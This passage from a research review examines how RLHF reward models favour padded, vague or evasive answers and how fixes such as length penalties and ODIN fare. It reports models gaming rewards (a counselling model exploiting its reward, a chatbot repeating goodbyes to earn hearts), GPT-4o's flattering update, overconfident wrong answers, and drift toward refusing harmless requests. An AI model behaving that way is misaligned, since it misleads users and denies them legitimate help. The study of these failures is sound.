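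The before-and-after results come from models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, trained to please a simulated shopper, and the increases were much smaller outside shopping. People also found the four kinds of language hard to identify. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement among human judges was 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words. The AI judge matched the majority of people in 70 to 90% of cases. The figures for false assurance are more reliable because they compare the assistant's claims with the listings, although a language model classified the claims. DeVilling's essay on overconfidence lacked this kind of measurement.

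### Whole responses as steps in a longer decision

A developer can lengthen the horizon and still treat each response as one action. *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) models a task with several responses as a decision process in which each whole response is one step and the next state depends on what the user or a software tool sends back. In the egg conversation, the assistant's question is the first action and "six minutes" is the second.

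When a task takes several steps, the order in which a model learns them matters. Suppose a model asks the cook the right question but then gives the wrong time in half of cases. Asking scores 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, well below the 0.7 for listing every time, so training would discourage the question. If the model first learns to use the cook's reply, asking scores 0.9. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies answering after the clarification as the remaining bottleneck in multi-turn question answering.

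SeeUPO therefore updates the last turn first and works backwards. Every turn starts with the same advantage *A*, based on the final reward. For turn *t*, the algorithm multiplies *A* by the change in probability of every later response:

$$W_t = A\prod_{k=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_k\mid h_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_k\mid h_k)}$$

Here *y_k* is the response at turn *k*, *h_k* is the conversation before it, and *T* is the last turn. Suppose the question leads equally often to a right time with an advantage of +0.3 and a wrong one with an advantage of −0.3. These average to zero, so on average the question is neither reinforced nor discouraged. If updating the last turn makes the right response 1.2 times as likely and the wrong one 0.8 times as likely, the weights become +0.36 and −0.24. Their average is +0.06, so the question is now reinforced.

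Hu and colleagues prove that working backwards leads to the best overall policy in their setting. The proof treats each turn as a separate agent, but the version they tested uses one set of parameters for all turns. On two tool-use benchmarks, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 60.8% with SeeUPO, compared with 39 to 42% with PPO, GRPO or GSPO. These tasks had no human user whose patience or wishes might change, so the results don't show how the algorithm affects padding or evasion.

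### The costs of looking further ahead

Most training of this kind relies on simulated users. Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both simulate a user who already knows the intended meaning and can state it when asked. A real cook may not know how cold the egg is, or may leave instead of answering. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that simulated users sometimes fail to end a conversation, and that training them to mention every part of their task encourages them to exploit the measure of how much they mention.

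Some errors in simulation do little damage. When researchers in the shopping study simulated outcomes with the assistant's own small model instead of one ten times its size, utility under PPO fell from 0.18 to 0.12. The assistant's statements to the customer did not affect whether the simulated product had the feature, so the assistant could not exploit the errors by changing what it said.

A simulated user who reacts to the assistant's wording offers less protection. *MIMESIS* (2026), for example, trains an assistant through repeated conversations with a simulated user that stays fixed, which gives the assistant time to learn its quirks. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a counselling model on a reward fitted to psychologists' preferences. The model still exploited the reward, even though it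 held several turns of conversation with a simulated user.

Credit also becomes harder to assign. *MICA* (2026), a study of emotional support, notes that a score for a whole conversation can show that it ended well but not which turns helped. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) describes a trade-off in which scoring only the next change in the user gives clean attribution but misses delayed effects, while a long horizon mixes in the effects of later replies. Its method compromises by simulating a limited number of turns after each response. Comparing eight replies, with three simulated futures of two exchanges for each, requires 48 further responses from the model and as many from the simulated user.

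Rewarding a response for what follows it can also reward the model for influencing the user. A model might persuade the cook that everyone prefers hard yolks, offer one long boiling time, and earn a full score without asking anything. The shopping test prevents this by fixing the customer's requirement before the conversation starts. But this rule would also penalize an assistant that changed someone's mind for good reasons, and one participant in the *CollabLLM* study praised the model for "making you think of things you never thought of".

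The position paper *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that ratings of single sessions favour momentary satisfaction, and that commercial goals for retention add to the pressure to provide it. If so, judging responses over a period long enough to include whether users return could worsen the problem, unless developers also measure whether users benefited from returning.

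## Whether people want the longer and vaguer answers

Padding and evasion count as failures of training only if people don't want them. If users like longer and vaguer answers, RLHF gives them roughly what they want, and there is less mismatch than critics say. If raters choose such answers but users would not, the problem comes from the raters' comparisons. If neither group wants them, it comes from the reward model.

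### Pairs of answers that differ in one feature

Ordinary comparisons can't separate these cases, because a longer answer usually differs from a shorter one in content too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore built pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature. They tested length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (broad statements that touch on many aspects of a question without saying anything concrete).

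GPT-4o answered each question, then rewrote the answer to strengthen one feature, for example by making it longer and changing nothing else. It then rewrote that version to weaken the same feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites and discarded the original, because rewriting leaves traces that would appear in only one of the two texts if a rewrite were compared with the original.

For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. Paid participants in the United States and Britain judged four of the features. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs because those questions were about language processing research and required specialist knowledge. Four open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, scored the same pairs. All four were trained on the same set of comparisons, published by Skywork.

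People preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models preferred it in 60.1%. People preferred the version with more jargon in 20.9% of pairs, and the reward models in 47.5%. The reward models chose the vaguer version about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the vagueness pairs. They disagreed on only about 15% of the structure pairs, where both people and reward models usually chose the list. In the sycophancy pairs, people chose the agreeable version about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often.

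Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured the correlation between each feature and an answer being chosen. Averaged over the five features, it was −0.12 for people, who mildly avoided the features, and +0.36 for a reward model, which favoured them.

The training data suggest how this could happen. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response contained jargon, raters chose that response 54.4% of the time. Yet people mostly rejected jargon when it was the main difference between two answers. Jargon may come with expertise in ordinary answers, so raters could reasonably choose those answers for their expertise while the reward model wrongly credits the jargon, even if neither raters nor users like it.

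The human results for length are less certain than the percentages suggest. The judges reached a majority on only 89 of the 100 pairs, and the reported agreement rate implies that all three agreed on only about one in six of those. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Some of the longer versions were also harder to read. In one, "reduces stress" became "notable reductions in cortisol levels associated with stress", so a participant who rejected it may have disliked the jargon more than the length. The vagueness result depends on three judges who had already classified vagueness as a fault.

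### When longer answers contain more

People's preferences look quite different when the longer answers come straight from models. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed PRISM, a set of conversations from late 2023 in which 1,396 people wrote their own prompts and rated 29,347 responses from 21 models from 1 to 100. They compared responses to the same prompt and controlled for the model that wrote each one. Of the twelve features they measured, length had the strongest link with the ratings. Ratings were 5.6 points higher for each standard deviation increase in length, compared with 3.7 for relevance to the prompt and 1.9 for lists and headings.

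Participants' written comments also support this. At least 24% asked for a longer or more detailed response at some point, and 7% asked for a shorter one. The true shares are probably higher, since the rules for finding such requests missed about four in five of them.

Responses in PRISM were capped in length and had a median of only 57 words. Going from 50 words to 100 often adds something useful, which may not be true of going from 300 to 600. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues similarly split a response's win rate with AI judges into "desirability", which covers qualities such as correctness and does not depend on length, and "information mass", which depends on length. On this account, longer responses win mainly because they contain more information. The GPT-4o rewrites were meant to add length without information, so it is consistent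 for people to like longer answers in PRISM and dislike padding in the controlled pairs.

Raters may still be partly responsible for the longer answers. PRISM's participants also judged longer responses to be more factual and informative, but nobody checked whether they were. In the WebGPT comparisons that Singhal and colleagues used, people chose the longer answer 56% of the time, which could mean that the longer answers had better content or only appeared to.

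People also differ in how much they favour longer answers. Chen and colleagues estimate that the effect of length on ratings averages 0.23 in standardised units, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the effect follows a bell curve, about one person in eleven rates longer answers lower. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave length less weight, so their requests reflected a real difference in taste.

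Whether people want longer answers also depends on the situation. In an experiment in *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a wordy restaurant recommendation made people more comfortable with their choice when they were dining with friends, but not when they were dining alone. In the 1,270 chat sessions analysed in *MemUse* (2026), satisfaction was higher with long, specific responses and lower with long, generic ones that ignored the user's reference to an earlier topic.

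Longer answers can also be judged by whether they help people understand, as well as by whether people are satisfied with them. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) examined how students responded to a tutoring model's replies. Each additional 100 words in a reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student then showed understanding, although concrete explanation was associated with higher odds. The tutor may have written more to students who were already confused, so this does not establish that shorter replies would have taught them better.

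### Whether people want evasion

The evidence on evasive answers depends on the kind of evasion, but people clearly dislike refusals. In PRISM, an increase of one standard deviation in refusal language was associated with a score 2.1 points lower. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found in an experiment that participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with invented ones, and least satisfied with refusals. Users' dislike of refusals is therefore not enough to determine when a model should refuse, since an honest "I can't answer that" may serve them better than an invented answer they find more satisfying.

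Hedging seems to matter much less to people. In PRISM, cautious phrases had almost no link with ratings (0.05 points). This is hard to reconcile with DeVilling's claim that raters give lower scores to answers that express doubt, although counting such phrases doesn't distinguish warranted doubt from needless hedging.

The only direct evidence on whether people want vaguer answers is the judgements of Bharadwaj and colleagues, who preferred specific answers on research topics. People with less expertise might judge differently, such as a cook who can't tell whether "until it is done to your taste" is useful advice.

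### Questions that need only a few words

Some requests leave little room for taste. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, built a benchmark called YapBench from 304 prompts for which a very short answer is enough. There are 60 unclear inputs, such as "help" or a row of dots, 126 questions with a single factual answer, and 118 requests for one line of code. For each prompt *i*, the researchers wrote the shortest answer that they considered correct, clear and sufficient. A model's score is the number of extra characters it writes:

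$$\text{YapScore}_i = \max\{0,\; L_i - B_i\}$$

Here *L_i* is the length of the model's answer and *B_i* the length of the minimal one. For the question "Who wrote 1984?", the minimal answer is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters. The answer "George Orwell wrote 1984." has 25, so it scores 12. The researchers take the median score in each category and average the three medians. They don't count formatting marks or any reasoning the model does before it answers.

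They tested 76 models and settings, with no added instructions. The table gives a selection, in extra characters.

| Model | Unclear input | Single fact | One line of code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GLM-4.7 | 138.5 | 58.5 | 2 | 66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 101 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167 |
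| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 | 285 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 | 426 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 | 540 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the table, was the least wordy. It had been through RLHF too, so RLHF does not always produce padding on simple questions. Borisov and colleagues found a slight tendency for newer models to write more, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21 across 57 models, which could easily be chance. Successive versions within a model family often differed far more. GLM-4.5 wrote about 1,400 extra characters and GLM-4.7 wrote 66, while the average for Gemini's Pro models fell by more than half between versions 2.5 and 3. Changes this large suggest that developers can control padding, although the benchmark doesn't show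 which part of training they changed.

YapBench defines a sufficient answer without asking users. It also assumes that the models' answers are correct, because the questions are easy, and does not check them. Its scoring penalises good clarifying questions, because the minimal answer to an unclear input is a stock phrase such as "Could you clarify your question?" and a more specific question gets a worse score. The benchmark does not cover other requests, where detail may help.

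The published results stop at December 2025, and developers have since replaced most of these models. *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI's guide to its November 2026 model describes the model as more concise by default and advises developers to reconsider old instructions to "be concise". This is the developer's own description and includes no measurement of surplus length. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* cites an earlier estimate, made in 2025 by the research group Epoch AI, that average output on benchmark questions was growing 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and fivefold for reasoning models. Those totals include useful reasoning, so they don't measure padding either.

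### Win rates at equal length

An evaluation that favours length can hide padding completely. Suppose training makes a model's answers three times as long but no better. If the evaluation shares the reward model's bias, the reward and the win rate rise together, and a developer who compares them finds no mismatch. AI judges are especially likely to hide padding in this way. When Bharadwaj and colleagues gave their rewritten pairs to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the judges' choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness.

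*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced the usual correction. AlpacaEval has an AI judge compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Its developers did not control for length at first, because people had shown similar biases in their data. Once the test became a public ranking, however, models could exploit the judge's bias in ways that would probably not have worked on people. The correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. In simplified form, it fits this formula to the judge's choices:

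$$P(\text{model beats baseline}) = \sigma(\theta + \varphi\, d)$$

Here *d* is the difference in length on a suitable scale, φ is the effect of that difference, and θ is the model's advantage at equal length. The full version also accounts for the difficulty of each instruction. The length-controlled win rate is the win rate when *d* is zero. If a model is only as good as the baseline but its extra length adds 0.5 to the sum in brackets, it wins 62% of ordinary comparisons and 50% at equal length.

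Chatbot Arena applies the same idea to people's votes. LMSYS (2024), the group that ran the site, published the method in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added length and counts of headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry model behind the ranking. They measured length as

$$\frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B}$$

where the two lengths are in tokens, so that 20 extra tokens count for a lot in a 40-token answer and for little in a 520-token one. Length turned out to be the dominant style factor. With style held constant, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone.

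In 2025, according to the blogger Goedecke, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 on a comparison site that seemed to have been tuned for long answers full of emojis, and it reached second place. The version Meta released came 32nd. He concludes that voters may genuinely prefer such answers. But visitors to a comparison site often ask questions to test the models, and may not need the answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking that tries to avoid this problem by asking people to compare two responses in the middle of their own chats. It too adjusts for length and formatting, as well as for loading time.

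These adjustments can correct too much for length. Li and colleagues point out that length and quality may go together, as when a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better. Controlling for length then removes credit for a real improvement. The adjustments can also correct too little. A padded answer gets the same adjusted score as a concise one with the same content, so padding isn't penalized even though the user has to read it. A model can therefore have a high length-controlled win rate and still give answers that are too long.

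### Learning from users' reactions

If raters are poor substitutes for users, developers could learn from users directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this at Meta, where users can put a heart on a chatbot's reply. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. They then added this reward, with different weights, to the usual rewards for helpfulness and safety.

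| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give hearts at the end of a chat, so the model learned to end chats. With the largest weight on hearts, it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had typed gibberish. Both new versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. Answers did not get longer, but Han and colleagues had designed their reward model so that its scores depended little on length, so the result doesn't show how hearts alone would have affected length. Hearts are also weak evidence about users who want a fact, because only about one message in a thousand gets a heart and most of the increase in hearts came from role-play, companionship and similar uses.

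Users' follow-up messages are more plentiful but hard to interpret. *WildReward* (2026) classified 10,000 of them and found only 1% to be positive. Some of the negative ones complained about correct refusals. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that users often praised a model after it complied with an improper request. They also used the content of complaints to write better answers for training, which helped on a test of short questions but not on one of longer, more complex requests.

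Complaints can be very informative about padding when users make them. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for a YES or NO on whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet", and replies that only YES or NO was wanted. The method then has the model reconsider its own answer with this complaint *o* in view, and gives each token a score:

$$A_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, o, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

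Tokens get negative scores if the model would be less likely to write them after reading the user's complaint, so training can penalize the surplus words without penalizing "YES". But if a user skims past the padding and closes the window, the model has no complaint to learn from.

Users' votes also depend on things other than the text. In *Worth the Wait?* (2026), the share of thumbs-up among rated answers was 41 percentage points lower when a stored answer appeared all at once than when a newly generated one appeared gradually.

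### The GPT-4o update

The clearest case of users approving of a change that was later judged bad for them is OpenAI's over-agreeable update to GPT-4o in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a reward based on users' ratings, better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The new model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

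OpenAI went ahead with the release because the trial results were good, despite its expert testers' doubts. It later called this the wrong decision, and has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when trial results are good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

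The update is evidence about flattery, and OpenAI does not report whether answers became longer or vaguer. But if users in a short trial can favour a model that harms them, then their preference for padded answers in such a trial would not prove that the padding was good for them.

### An experiment that could settle the question

To find out where the fault lies, researchers would need to know how raters judged each answer, how the person who asked judged it, and whether the task got done. They could recruit people with real tasks, such as cooking a meal or fixing a spreadsheet, and randomly give each person a concise answer, a padded one with the same content, a longer one with more content, or a vague one. Raters and a reward model would then compare the four answers. The likely results for the padded answer would point to different faults.

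| Raters prefer | People who asked prefer | Tasks with padded answers | What is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded | Padded | Go equally well | Little or nothing |
| Padded | Padded | Go worse | Using approval as the goal |
| Padded | Concise | Go equally well or worse | The raters' comparisons |
| Concise | Concise | Go equally well or worse | The reward model, if it scores padding higher |

Existing studies each cover part of this. The rewritten pairs fit the last row best, but the people judging them had not asked the questions and did not need the answers for anything. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts but had no task to complete. The tutoring study looked at what happened after the replies but did not control their length.

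The experiment would also have to be larger than these hundred-pair tests, because it would need to detect small preferences. Under a weak KL penalty, a policy trained on a 55% preference for padding can learn to pad almost every answer. It takes about 800 independent comparisons to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a 55% preference from an even split.

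## Whether a bias can be removed from the reward

When a reward model scores padding higher than people do, developers can try to correct the reward model. One view is that its biases are separate faults that developers can fix one by one. The opposing view is that a policy trained hard on an imperfect reward exploits whatever faults remain, so removing one bias makes another worse. Supporters of the first view can point to several remedies that have worked at least in part.

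### Penalties for length

The simplest remedy subtracts a charge for every token:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha\,\mathrm{len}(y)$$

Suppose the padded egg answer scores one point higher than the short one and is 100 tokens longer. Any per-token penalty α above 0.01 puts the short answer ahead. But the same penalty applies to useful text. If a cook asks how to poach an egg and 100 tokens of instructions add 0.8 points, an α of 0.01 subtracts 1 point, so the answer scores higher without them.

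The right length penalty may also change during training. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) notes that the relation between reward and length can shift as the policy's answers change, so it used a constant penalty weight, α, and tuned it. With Vicuna-7B, a chat model from 2023, the length penalty improved results among answers of similar length. A heavier KL penalty also limited length, but it kept the policy close to its starting point and lowered its win rate.

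Length penalties have had mixed results elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed the one that *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* adds to DPO. On Reddit summaries, with β at 0.05, the penalty cut the win rate from about 56% to about 45%. Researchers now also penalise length when they train reasoning models, and *Shorten After You're Right* (2026) found that doing so throughout training can make the model's reasoning collapse.

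A length penalty also does nothing about short evasive answers. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with a length penalty, and the models' win rates still declined late in training. Lamparth and colleagues report that the remaining fault was over-cautious refusal. Miao and colleagues showed this with examples but did not count how often a policy trained without the penalty refused, so the penalty may not have caused the refusals.

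### Separate outputs for length and quality

*ODIN* tries to separate length from quality inside the reward model. The reward model has two outputs, *r*_Q for quality and *r*_L for length, and the usual Bradley-Terry loss fits their sum to the raters' choices. Training also minimises

$$\big|\mathrm{corr}(r_Q,\mathrm{len})\big| - \mathrm{corr}(r_L,\mathrm{len})$$

This term is lowest, at −1, when *r*_L follows length perfectly and *r*_Q has no correlation with it. Another term pushes the two outputs to use different parts of the model's internal representation. After fitting, the developers discard *r*_L and train the policy on *r*_Q alone. If raters chose some answers only for their length, *r*_L can account for those choices, so *r*_Q doesn't have to.

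The researchers fitted this reward model to about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations. A rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. With GPT-4 as judge, policies trained on *r*_Q scored better than policies trained on an ordinary reward model at every average length from 210 tokens up, even though the ordinary runs had length penalties and more tuning. Eight students who compared answers of similar length also preferred those from ODIN, although they had been told to value brevity.

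The near-zero correlation overstates how much of the length bias ODIN removed. When people had chosen the shorter of two answers, ODIN's reward model agreed with them in 45.4% of pairs, compared with 39.3% for the ordinary reward model. When they had chosen the longer, it agreed in 82.4%, compared with 86.8%. People chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, so these figures imply that the ordinary model picked the longer answer about 78% of the time and ODIN's about 73%. ODIN therefore removed less than half of the excess over the rate at which people chose longer answers.

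Lamparth and colleagues describe later tests that were less favourable to ODIN. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) found that an ODIN policy won 28% of comparisons with an uncorrected one and lost 31%, though its answers were shorter (206 tokens against 261). Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) measured a length-controlled win rate of 12% for their ODIN policy and 19% for the uncorrected one. Their ODIN policy did worse than the model it started from, so that run may simply have failed.

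Bu and colleagues proposed keeping the length output and giving it a weight that depends on the prompt, so that a request for a detailed recipe can still get a longer answer. Their policy won 37% of comparisons with the uncorrected policy and lost 28%, and its answers were about an eighth shorter. This suggests that part of ODIN's problem was that it treated length as worthless for every prompt.

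### Counterexamples and fresh comparisons

After using rewritten pairs to show where reward models and people disagree, Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the disagreement. They searched the reward models' training data for pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as vagueness. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add the feature, and labelled the original chosen answer as better than the rewrite. Finally, they fine-tuned the reward models on a mix of these counterexamples and ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

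After training on counterexamples, the reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The models had not favoured lists or sycophancy more than people did, so training against them overcorrected. Developers therefore need to know what people want before they write counterexamples.

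The result for vagueness is encouraging because most other remedies deal only with length. When the researchers trained against several biases at once, the biases toward length, jargon and vagueness all improved. However, they tested the corrected reward models only on fixed pairs and did not train a policy with them. In each counterexample, the rejected answer was already the worse one, so a reward model could often rank the pair correctly without learning anything about the added feature.

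Counterexamples address only the faults that developers already know about. Fresh comparisons of the latest policy's answers can reveal others. Bai and colleagues collected such comparisons at Anthropic in 2022, updating their reward models and policies about once a week. They also trained two policies on equal amounts of data, one on comparisons of early models' replies and the other on a mixture that included later models' replies. Raters preferred the second. According to *ODIN*, however, this process is costly and relies on good ratings.

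### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

*Reward Bias Substitution* presents the main evidence for the opposing view. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a recent 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens and ran each setting with four random seeds.

They then tested the policies on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 open-ended questions from TriviaQA. For each open-ended question, the model also had to state how likely its answer was to be right. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The last row gives the probability that a correct answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one; guessing would give 50%.

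| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Correct answers ranked above wrong ones | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

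Without a penalty, training left accuracy and confidence unchanged. With the heavier penalty, the model's multiple-choice score held steady, but it gave more wrong answers to open questions and stated them more confidently. The researchers' explanation is that hedging takes words and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so a policy trained to use fewer tokens drops its hedges.

Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 points with the heavier one. Most of that increase came from accuracy, which fell 15 points, while confidence rose only 4. The study did not test whether confidence earned the trained policy more reward, and it did not count refusals. An overly heavy penalty might have damaged the answers in some other way and raised confidence as a side effect.

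The 8-point penalty was heavy. If the rewards were in Bradley-Terry units, 100 extra tokens would have had to raise an answer's win rate from 50% to above 99.9% to offset it. At 4 points, chance could explain the changes in accuracy and confidence, though four runs per setting could easily miss a moderate effect. Testing more settings between 0 and 8 would show whether a lighter penalty can shorten answers without the harm seen at 8 points.

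### The answers tested and the answers produced

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers, which Lamparth and colleagues call the audit distribution. The policy trained with that reward model produces different answers, so a correction that removes the link between reward and length in the collection may still leave or create a link in the policy's answers.

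A published correction for length bias fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the reward. In one test, five reward models each chose the best of 64 answers to every prompt, with and without the correction. On AlpacaEval, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all answers, but among answers to the same prompt it rose from 0.10 to 0.12.

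The two figures can differ because questions call for answers of different lengths. A question about the history of the omelette gets long answers and one about boiling time gets short ones, so a correlation across all answers partly reflects differences between the questions. But when a reward model chooses an answer, it compares only answers to the same question. This may also be why ODIN's reward model still picked the longer answer so often.

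The correction's effect on the chosen answers varied. The corrected choices had a length-controlled win rate against the uncorrected ones of slightly below 50% for two reward models, slightly above 50% for two and 50% for one. On mathematics problems, one reward model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Removing a length direction from the reward model's internal representation did better on AlpacaEval, with win rates of 51 to 54% for four reward models, but the win rate for the fifth was 46%.

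### Classes of outcome

Lamparth and colleagues classify a fix by comparing the policy trained with it to the policy trained without it. They check whether true quality changed and whether any biased feature other than the target changed.

| True quality | Other biased features stay the same | Another biased feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
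| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

They place the heavier length penalty in the bottom right cell because accuracy fell and confidence rose. Another class, audit-distribution sensitivity, covers corrections whose cell depends on which set of answers the developers used to calculate them.

The developer's next step depends on which of these has happened. If the penalty is only too strong, a lighter one may solve the problem. If it also removed information about quality that length carried, a lighter one will do less damage but may never beat having no penalty. If the policy has started exploiting another bias, the developer has to correct that bias too.

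### What tests on fixed answers cannot show

The researchers prove that no test that uses only the fixed test collection can always distinguish a success from a substitution or an overcorrection. In a simplified version of their example, the reward model adds up length, confidence and usefulness, although only usefulness matters. The three features are unrelated in the test collection, and the fix removes length from the sum.

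Now suppose that developers use this reward model to train four different policies. Their reference models differ only in how length goes together with the other features in their own answers. Under the KL penalty, the fix changes the average of feature *j* by

$$\Delta_j = -\frac{\rho_j}{\beta}$$

where ρ_j is the correlation between length and feature *j* in the reference model's answers, and each feature is in units of its own standard deviation. With β at 1, the results are:

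| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with usefulness | Change in confidence | Change in usefulness | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the last row, the reference model's longer answers tend to be more useful, so rewarding length had been helping. All four rows have the same reward model, fix and test collection, so any score calculated from the collection is also the same, even if the developer knows exactly how useful every answer in it is. Adding more questions or features to the collection would not change this.

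The classification counts a change in another feature as "substitution" whichever way that feature moves. The third row counts even though confidence falls, which makes the policy less biased in that respect. The theorem still holds if the sign of that one correlation is reversed, since confidence then rises by 0.5 and the rest of the proof is unchanged. A developer who reads that a fix led to "substitution" should therefore ask which way the other feature moved.

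The proof also requires the test collection to differ from what the reference model writes. If developers test on the reference model's own answers and know β, they can give each answer the weight it would have under the best policy and estimate the outcome without training. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this but warn that the estimate is unreliable when the trained policy favours answers the reference model rarely gives.

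The other theorem shows, more encouragingly, that developers can always identify the class if they measure true quality and every biased feature in the answers of both policies. This follows almost directly from how the classes are defined. The practical advice is to run best-of-*n* sampling or a short training run with the corrected reward model, using at least two reference models, and to track length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality.

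### Thirty published fixes

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, including several from 2026. None reported enough evidence to show, by this standard, that its fix worked. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, and for two of these the evidence came from the best-of-64 tests above. One of the two is the removal of a length direction, a method Lamparth and Fein had developed with others. Twelve reported better policies but did not track other features that might have changed. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the effect of the fix on a policy's quality.

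Missing evidence doesn't mean that a fix failed, and the twelve favourable results are still some evidence for the fixes. But no surveyed work measured the trained policy's confidence, which is the feature that changed in the Llama experiment.

Correcting a reward model's bias towards long answers is also likely to encourage refusals, because refusals are short. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet reduced a reward model's dependence on style by giving some training comparisons less weight. Accuracy fell by 44 points on one group of safety prompts where style should have made the choice easy. They traced the loss to comparisons in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. Giving these comparisons less weight moved the reward model towards favouring refusals of harmless requests. They did not train a policy, so it is unclear how often one would have refused.

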